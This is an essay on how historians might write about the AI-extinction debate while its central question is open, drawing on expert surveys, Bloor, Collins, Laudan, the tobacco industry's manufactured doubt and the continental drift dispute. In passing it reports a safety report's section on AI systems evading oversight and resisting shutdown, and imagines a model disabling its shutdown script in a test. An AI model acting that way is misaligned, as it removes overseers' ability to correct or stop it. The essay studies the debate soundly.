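# Writing the history of AI risk before its central question is settled

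## The unsettled question and the historian's problem

The history of AI risk is the history of the belief that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Versions of the belief go back decades. It now has a large literature, organisations that exist to act on it, and a place in national and international politics. Historians have begun to write about where it came from and why it spread, although no one yet knows whether it is true.

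One recent episode shows the difficulty. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage in making a language model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the news outlet Zeteo, reported that the post had 24 million views and collected warnings other researchers had given since. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, a report for Time magazine, credited the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

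A historian of this episode can already check Coxon's sentence, because it is a claim about what AI researchers believe. It could be accurate even if the researchers are mistaken about AI. Some of the evidence is public. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warned of "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond human ability to understand or control the results. That warning is much milder than an expectation of dying by 2030, so it only partly supports Coxon. The historian can also ask why news of this resignation spread so widely, and who gained from the attention.

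The historian cannot say whether this is a story of foresight or of error. Coxon may belong with the engineers who warned in January 1986 that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger fail, the night before they failed, or with the people who feared in 2008 that a new particle collider near Geneva would make a black hole and swallow the Earth. The documents of September 2026 are the same in both cases, so they cannot settle the question.

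### The central question

Participants in the dispute argue about many things, but the central question is whether advanced AI will cause, or would cause if not prevented, a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. "Advanced AI" means systems that match or surpass people across most intellectual work.

The words about prevention are there because a warning can be right even if the disaster never happens. If a town builds a levee on an engineer's advice and then stays dry, the engineer was not wrong about the river. The words about scale exclude AI-assisted fraud, mass unemployment, and even an accident that killed thousands. These would be serious harms, but they would not settle the central question. Permanent loss of control would count even if nobody died.

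The historian's sources are rarely this strict about terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical study of the sceptics' case, shows that writers on both sides switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. It also separates two routes to disaster that the literature often treats as one. In the first, people misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or have an accident with it. In the second, an AI system pursues goals of its own and people cannot stop it. A source who dismisses "AI doom" may be rejecting only one of these routes while finding the other plausible.

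### Evidence that the question is open

An open controversy is a dispute in which competent people still disagree and no accepted result has decided between them. Closure is the point at which the relevant experts stop treating a dispute as live, whether or not they are right. For example, the cause of stomach ulcers was a closed question around 1980, when most specialists wrongly accepted that excess acid was to blame. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then argued that a bacterium caused most cases, and the controversy was open for about a decade. By the mid-1990s it had closed again, in favour of the bacterium.

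There is no accepted result on AI. The closest thing to an official assessment is the report that came out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February and drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It distinguishes risks that have already caused documented harm from others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe". It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their dangers comes in slowly and is hard to assess. A separate section on loss of control covers systems that might evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,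 Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios vary widely.

The survey question closest to the central question comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The survey had 2,778 participants, of whom 1,321 answered this wording of the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the same data to report the full spread of their answers. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

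A researcher who answers 5% does not expect a catastrophe but has not ruled one out, and it would be odd to call a question closed when the chance of extinction is put at one in twenty. The survey also covers only half of the central question, because respondents were asked what will happen and not what would happen without prevention. Someone who thinks that advanced AI would be deadly if left alone, but trusts people to prevent that, should give a low number. So some of the low answers may come from people who share the worry. The figures are also from 2023, which is a long time ago in this field. The group that runs the survey carried out another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods listed those results as still to come.

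More recent forecasts address a related question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts and disagree widely with one another. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the organisers asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians. If AI progress is slow, so that in 2030 AI is no more than a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the medians are 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

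These medians do not directly answer the central question, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would fall far short of extinction, and a loss of control that killed no one would not count. They do show one source of disagreement, since the median forecast rises fivefold with the assumed speed of progress. Two experts can therefore disagree greatly about the danger only because they disagree about the pace. The panel's written reasons show another source, as some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before a catastrophe on that scale could happen.

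A large survey from University College London seems at first to be evidence against all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 4,260 responses from AI researchers in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at about 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

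But a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about faked videos, which are certain and already here. How the replies were sorted also matters, since a further 4% went into a separate category for alignment and control, which covers worries about whether AI will do what people want. The results of the two surveys are compatible. O'Donovan and colleagues do, however, object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty that is normal in science. That is a reasonable complaint, and a historian should treat such surveys as evidence of what a profession believes, not as measurements of the risk.

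More recent reports suggest otherwise. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can hold this policy view for reasons unrelated to extinction, but the result would be surprising if the profession had dropped the subject.

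The only apparent agreement is among AI language models, and it is misleading. Kauk put the 2023 question, word for word, to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments, and that AI systems may be conveying a consensus that does not exist among people. This matters particularly for historians who use such systems to summarise the state of opinion.

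The people behind the percentages know the field well and contradict one another. Paul Christiano wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in the week of Coxon's resignation, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in April 2024 that the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity was "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Her statement, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, is more than two years older than Christiano's, and AI has advanced a great deal in between. She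 also complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from more pressing problems, which could be true whatever the answer to the central question.

The disagreement may persist partly because it is not wholly technical. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the prior question of whether AI will transform society at all, and traces that dispute largely to general beliefs about history and technology: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress keeps accelerating or levels off. The paper also describes a public figure treating an open question as settled. In May 2023 a large group of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a danger. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning of "scientists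 and experts" as though the field agreed, which it did not then and does not now.

### Knowing how it ends

Historians usually write about disputes whose outcome they know. Knowing the outcome is useful, but it also distorts their view in ways that historians and psychologists have long studied.

In 1931 the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield published a short book called *The Whig Interpretation of History*. The Whigs were the English party of Parliament and the Protestant succession, and Butterfield complained that too many historians wrote the past as the story of how such people had won. The term "Whig history" now applies well beyond English politics, to any history that sorts past people by whether they helped or hindered what is now accepted. Butterfield's favourite example was the Reformation. A Whig historian starts from modern religious liberty, looks back for its supporters,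 and credits Martin Luther, which misrepresents Luther and misses how toleration came about. Luther did not set out to let everyone worship as they pleased. On Butterfield's account, toleration grew out of the long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, neither of whom had wanted it, once neither could destroy the other.

Unlike the habit of writing that Butterfield described, hindsight bias is a habit of mind in which people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an experiment about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Participants read a short account of the fighting and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had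 really occurred, and asked how likely all four had been in light of the events described.

| Outcome | Average probability from readers told no outcome | Average probability from readers told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

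Every outcome looked more likely to the people who thought it had happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but their estimates were still inflated.

The four reports contradicted one another, so at least three of the four groups had been told something false, yet the effect appeared in those groups too. People can therefore look back on an event as predictable because they are convinced of its outcome, even if they are wrong. This matters for disputes that are still unsettled. A historian who feels sure that AI will end in catastrophe, or sure that it will not, is in much the same position as a reader whom Fischhoff had told about a Gurkha victory.

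### Bloor's four tenets

David Bloor, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, went further than Butterfield. Sociologists of science had tended to study only false theories, looking for the prejudice or money behind them. True theories seemed to need no such explanation, because scientists had believed them because they were true. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor proposed four tenets for what he called the strong programme in the sociology of knowledge, which would treat true and false theories alike.

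Phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals the strength of a person's mental faculties, can illustrate Bloor's four tenets. It won a large following in Edinburgh in the 1820s, and leading men at the university attacked it. Under the first tenet, causality, the historian looks for the conditions that brought people to their beliefs. Bloor allowed that some of these conditions would not be social, so the historian of phrenology may point to the plaster casts that its followers handled as well as to the clubs they joined. The second tenet, impartiality, requires explanations for true and false beliefs, and for rational and irrational ones. The historian therefore can't explain the phrenologists' beliefs at length and then say that the professors rejected the doctrine because it was wrong. Under the third, symmetry, the same kinds of causes should explain true and false beliefs.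 The last tenet, reflexivity, applies the method to those who use it, so the historian's own certainty that phrenology is nonsense has causes too, as does Bloor's sociology.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. Impartiality requires historians to explain both true and false beliefs, while symmetry requires them to consider the same kinds of causes for both. Suppose a historian explains the phrenologists' beliefs by their social ambitions, and the professors' beliefs by what they had seen when they dissected brains. The account is impartial because it explains both sets of beliefs, but it is not symmetrical because it uses only ambition to explain the false beliefs and only evidence to explain the true ones. A symmetrical account would consider evidence and ambition in both camps, including what the phrenologists had observed and how they reasoned from it, and what the professors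 stood to lose if a popular new science took away their audience. It might still find that ambition mattered more on one side than on the other. Many of Bloor's critics accept impartiality but reject symmetry. Whether a historian who does not know the true answer must accept both is a separate dispute.

The distinction already matters in the dispute over AI. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls the pessimists "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". They also cite the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the optimists' outlook to a political ideology more than to science. A historian could adopt either diagnosis and explain the other camp by its arguments and experiments. The account would be impartial because it explained both camps, but it would attribute motives to one and reasons to the other while the central question was still open.

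## What an open question does and does not require of the historian

Bloor derived the symmetry principle from a general view of knowledge that many historians reject. An open controversy seems to lead to the same principle by a shorter route, one that involves no theory of knowledge:

1. An asymmetric history explains true beliefs by the evidence for them, and false beliefs by social or psychological causes such as ambition, fear or money.
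2. To write such a history, the historian has to know which beliefs are true.
3. Nobody yet knows the answer to the central question about AI.
4. So nobody is yet in a position to write an asymmetric history of people's beliefs about it.

Someone who thinks Bloor was wrong about phrenology can accept every step of this argument. Phrenology is false, and a historian who knows that can at least try to explain the phrenologists' beliefs in one way and the professors' in another. No historian can try this with AI risk, because no one yet knows which side is right. The argument rules out only explanations that depend on knowing which side is right, and it leaves most of Bloor's principle unproved.

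### Why asymmetric history needs the answer

The sociologist Harry Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, illustrates the problem with an example from religion. Many people in the south of Ireland believe that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ, while many in Northern Ireland believe that they only represent them. A sociologist would ordinarily explain both beliefs by upbringing, which leaves open who is right because children learn both true and false things from their parents. A sociologist who gave an asymmetric account would take a side by explaining the northerners' belief by their upbringing but the southerners' belief by their ability to perceive that the bread and wine really do change.

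The account of the southerners makes two claims: that the change happens, and that believers perceive it more or less directly. Collins thinks the second claim fails for nearly all of science, where people reach their conclusions through long chains of inference and trust in colleagues. It fails for the central question for a simpler reason, which is that a catastrophe in 2040 could not cause anyone to expect it in 2026. By contrast, lunar mountains cast the shadows Galileo saw through his telescope in 1609, so the mountains were among the causes of his belief in them. At most, a historian could say that some people noticed features of the AI systems of their day that later led to disaster, as an engineer might notice a weak levee before a flood. That would be an explanation by evidence, and the historian would have to show what they had noticed.

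Even the moon's mountains explain less about why Galileo believed in them than one might expect. The Jesuit mathematician Christopher Clavius knew of the same markings but thought it more likely that the moon was smooth, with parts of differing density inside. The mountains therefore helped to cause his mistake as well as Galileo's correct conclusion.

### How much the historian must give up

By this argument, the historian cannot say that people believed something because it was true, or that they must have had a hidden motive because it was false.

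*What's wrong with relativism?* (Collins, 1998) describes a case in which the historian knows the answer and should still set it aside. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried and failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether, which physicists then thought carried light. Dayton Miller later reported a movement of 11 kilometres per second, using what physicists took to be the most sensitive instrument of its kind, and won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Physicists now know from special relativity that Miller had made some mistake. But a historian who asks why most physicists preferred the earlier result cannot answer that relativity is true, because physicists at the time did not know that in the way people know it now, and explaining how an argument ended by citing its outcome is circular.

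Collins calls this rule methodological relativism. Someone who follows it can believe in the theory of relativity as firmly as any physicist. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he says that he has treated relativism as a matter of method since 1980. Historians of AI risk don't have to make an effort to forget how their central question was settled, as historians of the ether do, because it is still open.

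Collins also holds to a stricter version, in which the analyst acts as though the natural world had no effect on people's beliefs about it. Bloor never went that far. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he objects that Collins treats science like the pictures people see in a fire, which depend little on the flames. He also insists that his own programme never implied that evidence has no influence on scientists.

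The open question does not support Collins on this point. It concerns advanced AI, and people know a good deal about the AI that already exists. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, said in 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. A historian may explain that change partly by the improvement in language models. That they improved is a settled component claim, one of the separate, testable claims that make up a broad position on AI risk, and it stays settled whether or not later models prove dangerous. Under Collins's stricter rule, the historian could say only that Hinton believed the models had improved, which discards a cause that everyone accepts. Such caution is useful only where the observation itself is in dispute. For example, if a model in a test disables the script that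 would shut it down, researchers may disagree about whether it was pursuing a goal or had misread its instructions, and the historian should describe how each interpretation won supporters.

Bloor's symmetry principle requires that the same kinds of causes explain beliefs on both sides, but not knowing which side is right does not show that they do. Two people may bet on opposite results of an unfinished football match, one after studying both teams and the other because a cousin is playing. Their reasons differ in kind even though nobody yet knows the result. But the historian cannot infer the kind of cause from the side a person took. Andreessen's charge that the pessimists are "self-interested opportunists" is a hypothesis about particular people, which letters and contracts might confirm or refute. The historian has to look for the same evidence about investors who call AI safe.

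An open question also doesn't imply that the two answers are equally likely. Bloor told Briatte that critics had confused "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs with the idea that all beliefs are equally valid, which he rejects. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 5%, but the question would be just as open if it had been 60%. A historian can explain both camps with the same care without calling their answers equally likely or giving them the same number of pages.

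An estimate of 5% does not justify treating the worried as mistaken and looking for the causes of their mistake. The figure comes from people inside the dispute, so the historian would be using one group of participants' estimates to diagnose another. It also isn't clear whom the diagnosis would cover. A researcher who said 5% in 2023 will not have been wrong if the century passes without a catastrophe, and would not obviously have been wrong if one occurred. Much of the profession holds a view of this sort, and an asymmetric history, which depends on sorting people into right and wrong, could not easily classify them even after the answer was known.

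### Laudan's objection and Bloor's reply

A defender of asymmetric history can avoid the argument by sorting beliefs according to how well people reasoned rather than whether the beliefs are true, which requires no answer to the central question. The American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed such a rule in 1977. *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* (Freedman, 2005) quotes his rule that the sociology of knowledge may explain a belief only if the belief's rational merits cannot. A historian of AI who followed Laudan would explain well-argued positions by their arguments and look for social causes only behind the rest.

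In 1981 Laudan attacked Bloor in an article called "The Pseudo-Science of Science?", whose main steps Feher (1996) sets out. Laudan divided symmetry into three claims: that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs (epistemic symmetry), rational and irrational beliefs (rational symmetry), and successful and unsuccessful beliefs (pragmatic symmetry). The argument from openness concerns epistemic symmetry, because it depends on not knowing what is true. It does not apply to rational symmetry, which Laudan thought was false. He defined a belief as rational if the person can give reasons for it and can show that the reasons came before the belief. Irrational beliefs don't come from such reasoning, so he concluded that the two kinds must have different explanations.

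Suppose one researcher reads the argument that a system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. She looks for flaws, finds none and begins to worry. Another joins a laboratory where everyone worries and comes to worry too. They hold the same belief for different kinds of reasons, and Laudan seems right that a historian should explain them differently. But both are on the same side of the debate, so sorting people by how they reasoned may divide each side rather than separate the two.

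Bloor replied that Laudan had changed the meaning of "rational", using it first to describe how someone came to a belief and later as a term of approval, and shifting it from individuals to groups. Feher makes a similar objection with an example from the philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith, about a person who believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. This person had a reason before forming the belief, so the belief is rational by Laudan's definition. Laudan could answer that the number of virtues doesn't count as a reason, but then he would be judging the belief by modern standards.

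Judgments of past beliefs change over time. Galileo dismissed Kepler's idea that the moon's attraction causes the tides as occult thinking, and preferred a theory of his own that physicists now reject. If historians explained favorably judged beliefs in one way and unfavorably judged beliefs in another, they would have had to revise their account of why Kepler believed in lunar attraction, although nothing in his life had changed.

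This is a good objection to using grades as explanations, but not to giving them. A historian can report what persuaded the believer in seven planets and add that it was a bad reason. Historians can judge the reasoning behind a past belief by how well the evidence available at the time supported it. Only a judgment of outcome, whether the belief turned out true or false, has to wait for an answer to the central question. For example, someone who cites Kauk's 241 language models as 241 independent pieces of evidence for a 10% risk has reasoned badly, even if the risk is exactly 10%.

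Freedman gives another reason to keep such judgments. She grants Bloor that standards of good reasoning are social customs, like table manners, but points out that customs have effects. People who test a belief against the evidence because their community expects it reach that belief differently from people moved by a grudge or a mind-altering drug. If these all count as the same type of cause, the word "type" means very little, and Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes never listed types that would settle whether they do. So a historian can explain every belief, as impartiality requires, without promising in advance that the explanations will be of the same kind.

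Choosing the standards by which to judge arguments is harder, because people in the AI dispute disagree about whether thought experiments count as evidence, how far one may extend a trend, and whether it makes sense to put a probability on an event without precedent. A historian who grades an argument from 2014 by one camp's preferences takes a side in the dispute. It is safer to use standards that both camps professed at the time, such as quoting opponents accurately and admitting when a prediction has failed.

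Even Collins was prepared to defend physicists' conduct in a dispute over gravitational waves without ruling on whether they were right. In *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, Iseda recounts Collins's exchange with Allan Franklin, who argued that the physicists had good scientific reasons to reject a claim to have detected the waves. Collins answered that he had never called the physicists unreasonable, and added that what counts as reasonable is a social matter and does not come from physics.

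### Manufactured doubt

The argument from openness assumes that nobody knows the answer, and a historian may reject that assumption. One who finds the case for catastrophe conclusive will say that she does know, and that researchers who put the risk at 5% have not followed the reasoning. Another will think that whether AI could cause human extinction is no more an open question than whether astrology works. Either could be right, because some people reach the correct answer before a dispute closes, as Marshall and Warren did about the cause of ulcers.

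A historian who is convinced of one side, even correctly, cannot use that conviction to explain other people's beliefs to readers who do not share it. The historian would have to prove the case about AI in the same book, which would make the book a contribution to the dispute as well as a history of it. That is fine if the author says so. Collins adds that an analyst's sense of which side is right may come, unnoticed, from the analyst's own upbringing, which is a reason to distrust it.

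A more serious worry is that someone may be keeping the question open on purpose. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American tobacco companies did this. In December 1953, after studies of smokers and experiments on mice had linked tobacco to cancer, company heads met in New York and turned to a public relations firm. The industry then paid for research, some of it respectable work on other causes of cancer, and pressed journalists to report both sides. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." A historian in 1965 who counted the doctors on each side and declared the question open would have been helping the industry spread doubt.

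That historian could have done better by asking how much disagreement remained among people whose income did not depend on the answer. By 1965, little remained. The US Surgeon General had let the tobacco industry veto candidates for the committee that reviewed the evidence, and in 1964 the committee still concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

With AI, much disagreement remains. The forecasting panel is divided, and not all its members work in industry. Mitchell, who thinks the danger very unlikely, works at an independent research institute. There is also no equivalent of the 1964 report. But industry employs or funds many of the researchers who answer surveys, so nobody can cleanly separate the paid opinions from the others. A company might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to advertise the power of its products, and critics accuse AI companies of both.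 Much of what historians know about the tobacco campaign comes from company files that became public through lawsuits decades later. A historian writing about AI now cannot rule out a similar campaign, but can say that the disagreement looks too wide, and its sources too varied, for a campaign to explain all of it.

### Who decides that a dispute is open

Whether a dispute is closed depends on the relevant experts, so someone has to decide who those experts are. This was fairly easy for smoking because the question belonged to medicine and statistics, but the central question about AI belongs to no single field. The people who build AI systems know most about how the systems work, but the answer also depends on how companies and governments would respond to a warning, and few machine-learning researchers have studied that.

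The choice of experts can skew the result. Specialists in AI safety are likely to be worried, because worry led many of them into the field. O'Donovan and colleagues found that among AI researchers in general, few named existential risk as their main worry. A historian who calls the question open should therefore say whose opinions were counted. The choice matters less here, because participants disagreed widely within both the 2023 survey and the forecasting panel. If either group had been nearly unanimous, the historian would have had to defend choosing it over the other.

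Collins would allow an asymmetric history only once a consensus is so complete that a dissenter seems close to crazy, like someone who denied that radio telescopes detect stars. He mocks philosophers who write one sooner and calls the result "premature Whig history".

The tobacco case shows the problem with setting the bar for closing a question so high. R. A. Fisher, perhaps the greatest statistician of the century, argued until his death in 1962 that the link between smoking and cancer might not be causal. He was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers, but his competence was not in doubt. If one eminent dissenter can keep a question open, then anyone who can find and fund such a dissenter can keep it open too. A lower bar risks closing a question too early, as it would have done around 1980 with the wrong answer about what causes ulcers. No bar avoids both errors, so the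 historian has to judge which is more likely in each case.

### Captives of controversy

Suppose the question is open and a historian studies both camps with equal curiosity. People in both camps can read the result, and *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) describes how people in a dispute use such studies. Scott, Richards and Martin all worked at the University of Wollongong in Australia, and each had tried to study a current dispute without taking sides.

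Pam Scott studied a plan to import live foot-and-mouth virus into a new Australian laboratory for animal diseases. Farmers, who learned of the plan in 1981, feared that an outbreak would shut them out of export markets. The laboratory's supporters, mainly veterinary scientists, officials and the national research agency CSIRO, called the farmers irrational. Scott had no stake in the matter and knew almost nothing about it when she began. She showed that politics and values had shaped the supporters' decisions too. Opponents of the laboratory circulated her papers and invited her to address farmers' groups, while one supporter called a paper of hers a "mischievous beat-up". CSIRO had opened its files on condition that she clear her writing with the agency, and it constantly challenged her conclusions.

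Brian Martin studied the fluoridation of drinking water, which most dental and health authorities favoured. A colleague of his was a prominent critic of fluoridation, but Martin did not feel strongly about the issue and went on drinking fluoridated water. He interviewed eleven leading supporters and six leading opponents in Australia, and sent them all a draft article. Five opponents sent comments. Only two supporters replied, one to say he wanted no association with the article and the other to ask Martin to leave his name out. When Martin later asked for comments on a book manuscript, all three opponents he approached sent them, as did four of the twelve supporters.

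Evelleen Richards studied an American dispute over whether very large doses of vitamin C could help to control cancer. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron held that they could, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, had gone against them. Pauling and Cameron gave Richards an office, a photocopier and several months with their private correspondence. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published both trials, said he was too busy for an interview, and the director of the National Cancer Institute sent a stand-in for an hour. Charles Moertel, one of the Mayo Clinic's cancer specialists, admired her paper's examination of the case for vitamin C but condemned the part that examined conventional cancer research in the same way. Cameron said he might have written the paper himself. Richards eventually disputed a US government agency's draft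 account of the trials, and concluded that she too had become caught up in the controversy.

Scott and colleagues concluded that a symmetrical study is "almost always" more useful to the side with less scientific credibility. That side is used to being called irrational, so it gains from an account that takes its reasons seriously. The more credible side loses the privilege of having sociologists explain only its opponents. As a result, the less credible side courts the researcher and the more credible side becomes guarded.

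Three cases from three colleagues cannot establish "almost always". Each case also had a recognised scientific establishment on one side, which the AI dispute may lack. Most experts, for example, did not regard fluoridation as an open question. Without such an establishment, the effect might be weaker or harder to predict.

Access could also work against the people who granted it. Richards could examine Pauling's and Cameron's private motives in detail, but their opponents appeared mostly through published papers and so might have looked less biased than they were. A historian of AI risk faces a similar imbalance. Much of the early case for the danger took shape on public blogs and forums, where anyone can still read the hesitations and quarrels, while AI companies keep most of their internal arguments private.

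In the 1970s Collins and Trevor Pinch studied the dispute over psychic phenomena, and both sides took their work as support for the parapsychologists. *Captives and Victims*, Collins's 1991 reply to the Wollongong group, accepted nearly all of their description but rejected their conclusion that neutrality was a myth. Collins held that neutrality is a matter of how researchers work, and that they cannot control what others do with the results. Physicists may leave nuclear weapons research because they fear the weapons, without thinking that this fear distorted their measurements. Collins worried that charlatans might exploit his work on parapsychology, but he did not see that as evidence of a flaw in it. He also thought the Wollongong position unwise, because governments already dismiss unwelcome research on poverty or unemployment as political, and sociologists who give up the claim to neutrality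 make that easier.

Martin, Richards and Scott (1991) answered in *Who's a Captive?* that researchers who know whom a symmetrical method usually helps are not neutral when they choose it. They added that the method affects what researchers can find out, because it gives them access to one side and cuts off access to the other.

Their point about choice proves less than they suggest. An asymmetric method also helps someone, and so may a decision not to publish. If that is enough to make a choice partisan, every choice is partisan, and the historian still has to pick the method that gives the most accurate account. Their point about access is stronger because it concerns the evidence. However fairly Martin reasoned, he had fuller comments from one side than from the other. Collins's distinction between a study and its effects does not hold when the effects of one paper determine who will talk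 to the researcher for the next. Martin could not make the supporters answer, but he could publish the numbers, which let readers see where his evidence was thin.

### Which side of the AI dispute has less authority

In *Captivity and Commitment*, Martin (1998) corrects a common misreading of the Wollongong claim, which concerned scientific credibility rather than money or power. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore had imagined dying smokers suing a tobacco company, and pointed out that a symmetrical study might help the company, the richer side. Martin replied that this was what the claim predicted, because the company had less scientific credibility.

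Martin had seen something similar in the 1980s while writing about nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet. A prominent critic welcomed his drafts, while more than one proponent reacted with hostility. Martin judged that the proponents had greater scientific weight, although their opponents included the US Department of Defense.

So we cannot tell from the wealth of AI companies and their investors which side a symmetrical history would help. In the early 2000s, most AI researchers ignored the idea of an AI catastrophe, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the idea's most persistent advocate, held no university post. A symmetrical history of that period would probably help the worried side, because it would treat people the profession had overlooked as serious thinkers.

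Since 2023 it has been much harder to say which side is the outsider. Those who take the danger seriously can point to the statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and to an international scientific report that devotes a section to loss of control. Those who do not can point to how few AI researchers named existential risk to O'Donovan and colleagues. A government adviser who has read the report may see the outright sceptic as the outsider, while researchers at a machine learning conference may still see the person who expects extinction that way. The same history could therefore help one side with the adviser and the other with the researchers.

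The dispute also has more than two sides. Critics such as Gebru object to both the optimists' promises and the talk of extinction, and may feel that they have less authority than either of those camps. Martin notes that the anthropologist David Hess, who studied disputes over the paranormal, traced several boundaries between groups instead of one, and argued that more than one group could capture a researcher. A historian of AI risk is unlikely to know in advance which group will try. The Wollongong cases suggest keeping a record of who answers letters, who opens their files, and who asks for copies to pass on.

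## Continental drift: accounts written before and after plate tectonics

Geologists argued for more than half a century about whether the continents move, and several of them wrote histories of the argument before it ended. It ended in the late 1960s, when nearly all geologists came to agree that the continents move. Readers can now check which of the statements these writers made in 1929, 1937 or 1948 are still accurate.

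### The dispute

On 6 January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that today's continents are pieces of a single landmass that split and drifted apart. He had noticed on a map how well Brazil would fit against Africa, and later read that the two places shared fossils of species that could not have crossed an ocean. Geologists usually explained such fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that continents consist of lighter rock than the layer beneath and float on it, so a land bridge could not sink to the ocean floor. He expanded the idea into a book, which went through four editions between 1915 and 1929.

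Critics attacked nearly every part of Wegener's theory. They doubted that the coasts really matched, and in 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed that narrow links like the isthmus of Panama had once joined continents that never moved. The théory was most vulnerable on the forces involved. Wegener thought the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along, and his critics showed that these forces were far too weak. Frankel writes in *The Continental Drift Controversy*, a four-volume history published from 2012, that by the 1930s drift had lost ground to the older belief in fixed continents, and that many geology courses ignored it or gave it a footnote.

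New evidence came in the 1950s from magnetism. Many rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed, and the steepness of that direction shows how far the rock then lay from the magnetic pole. Physicists used rocks of different ages to trace where the pole seemed to have been, as seen from each continent. If the continents had stayed still, these paths would have matched. They differed, in a way that made sense only if the continents had moved relative to one another, much as Wegener had said. The statistician R. A. Fisher was amused by the effect on geologists, whom he pictured "timidly peering out of their holes", but most geologists took little notice.

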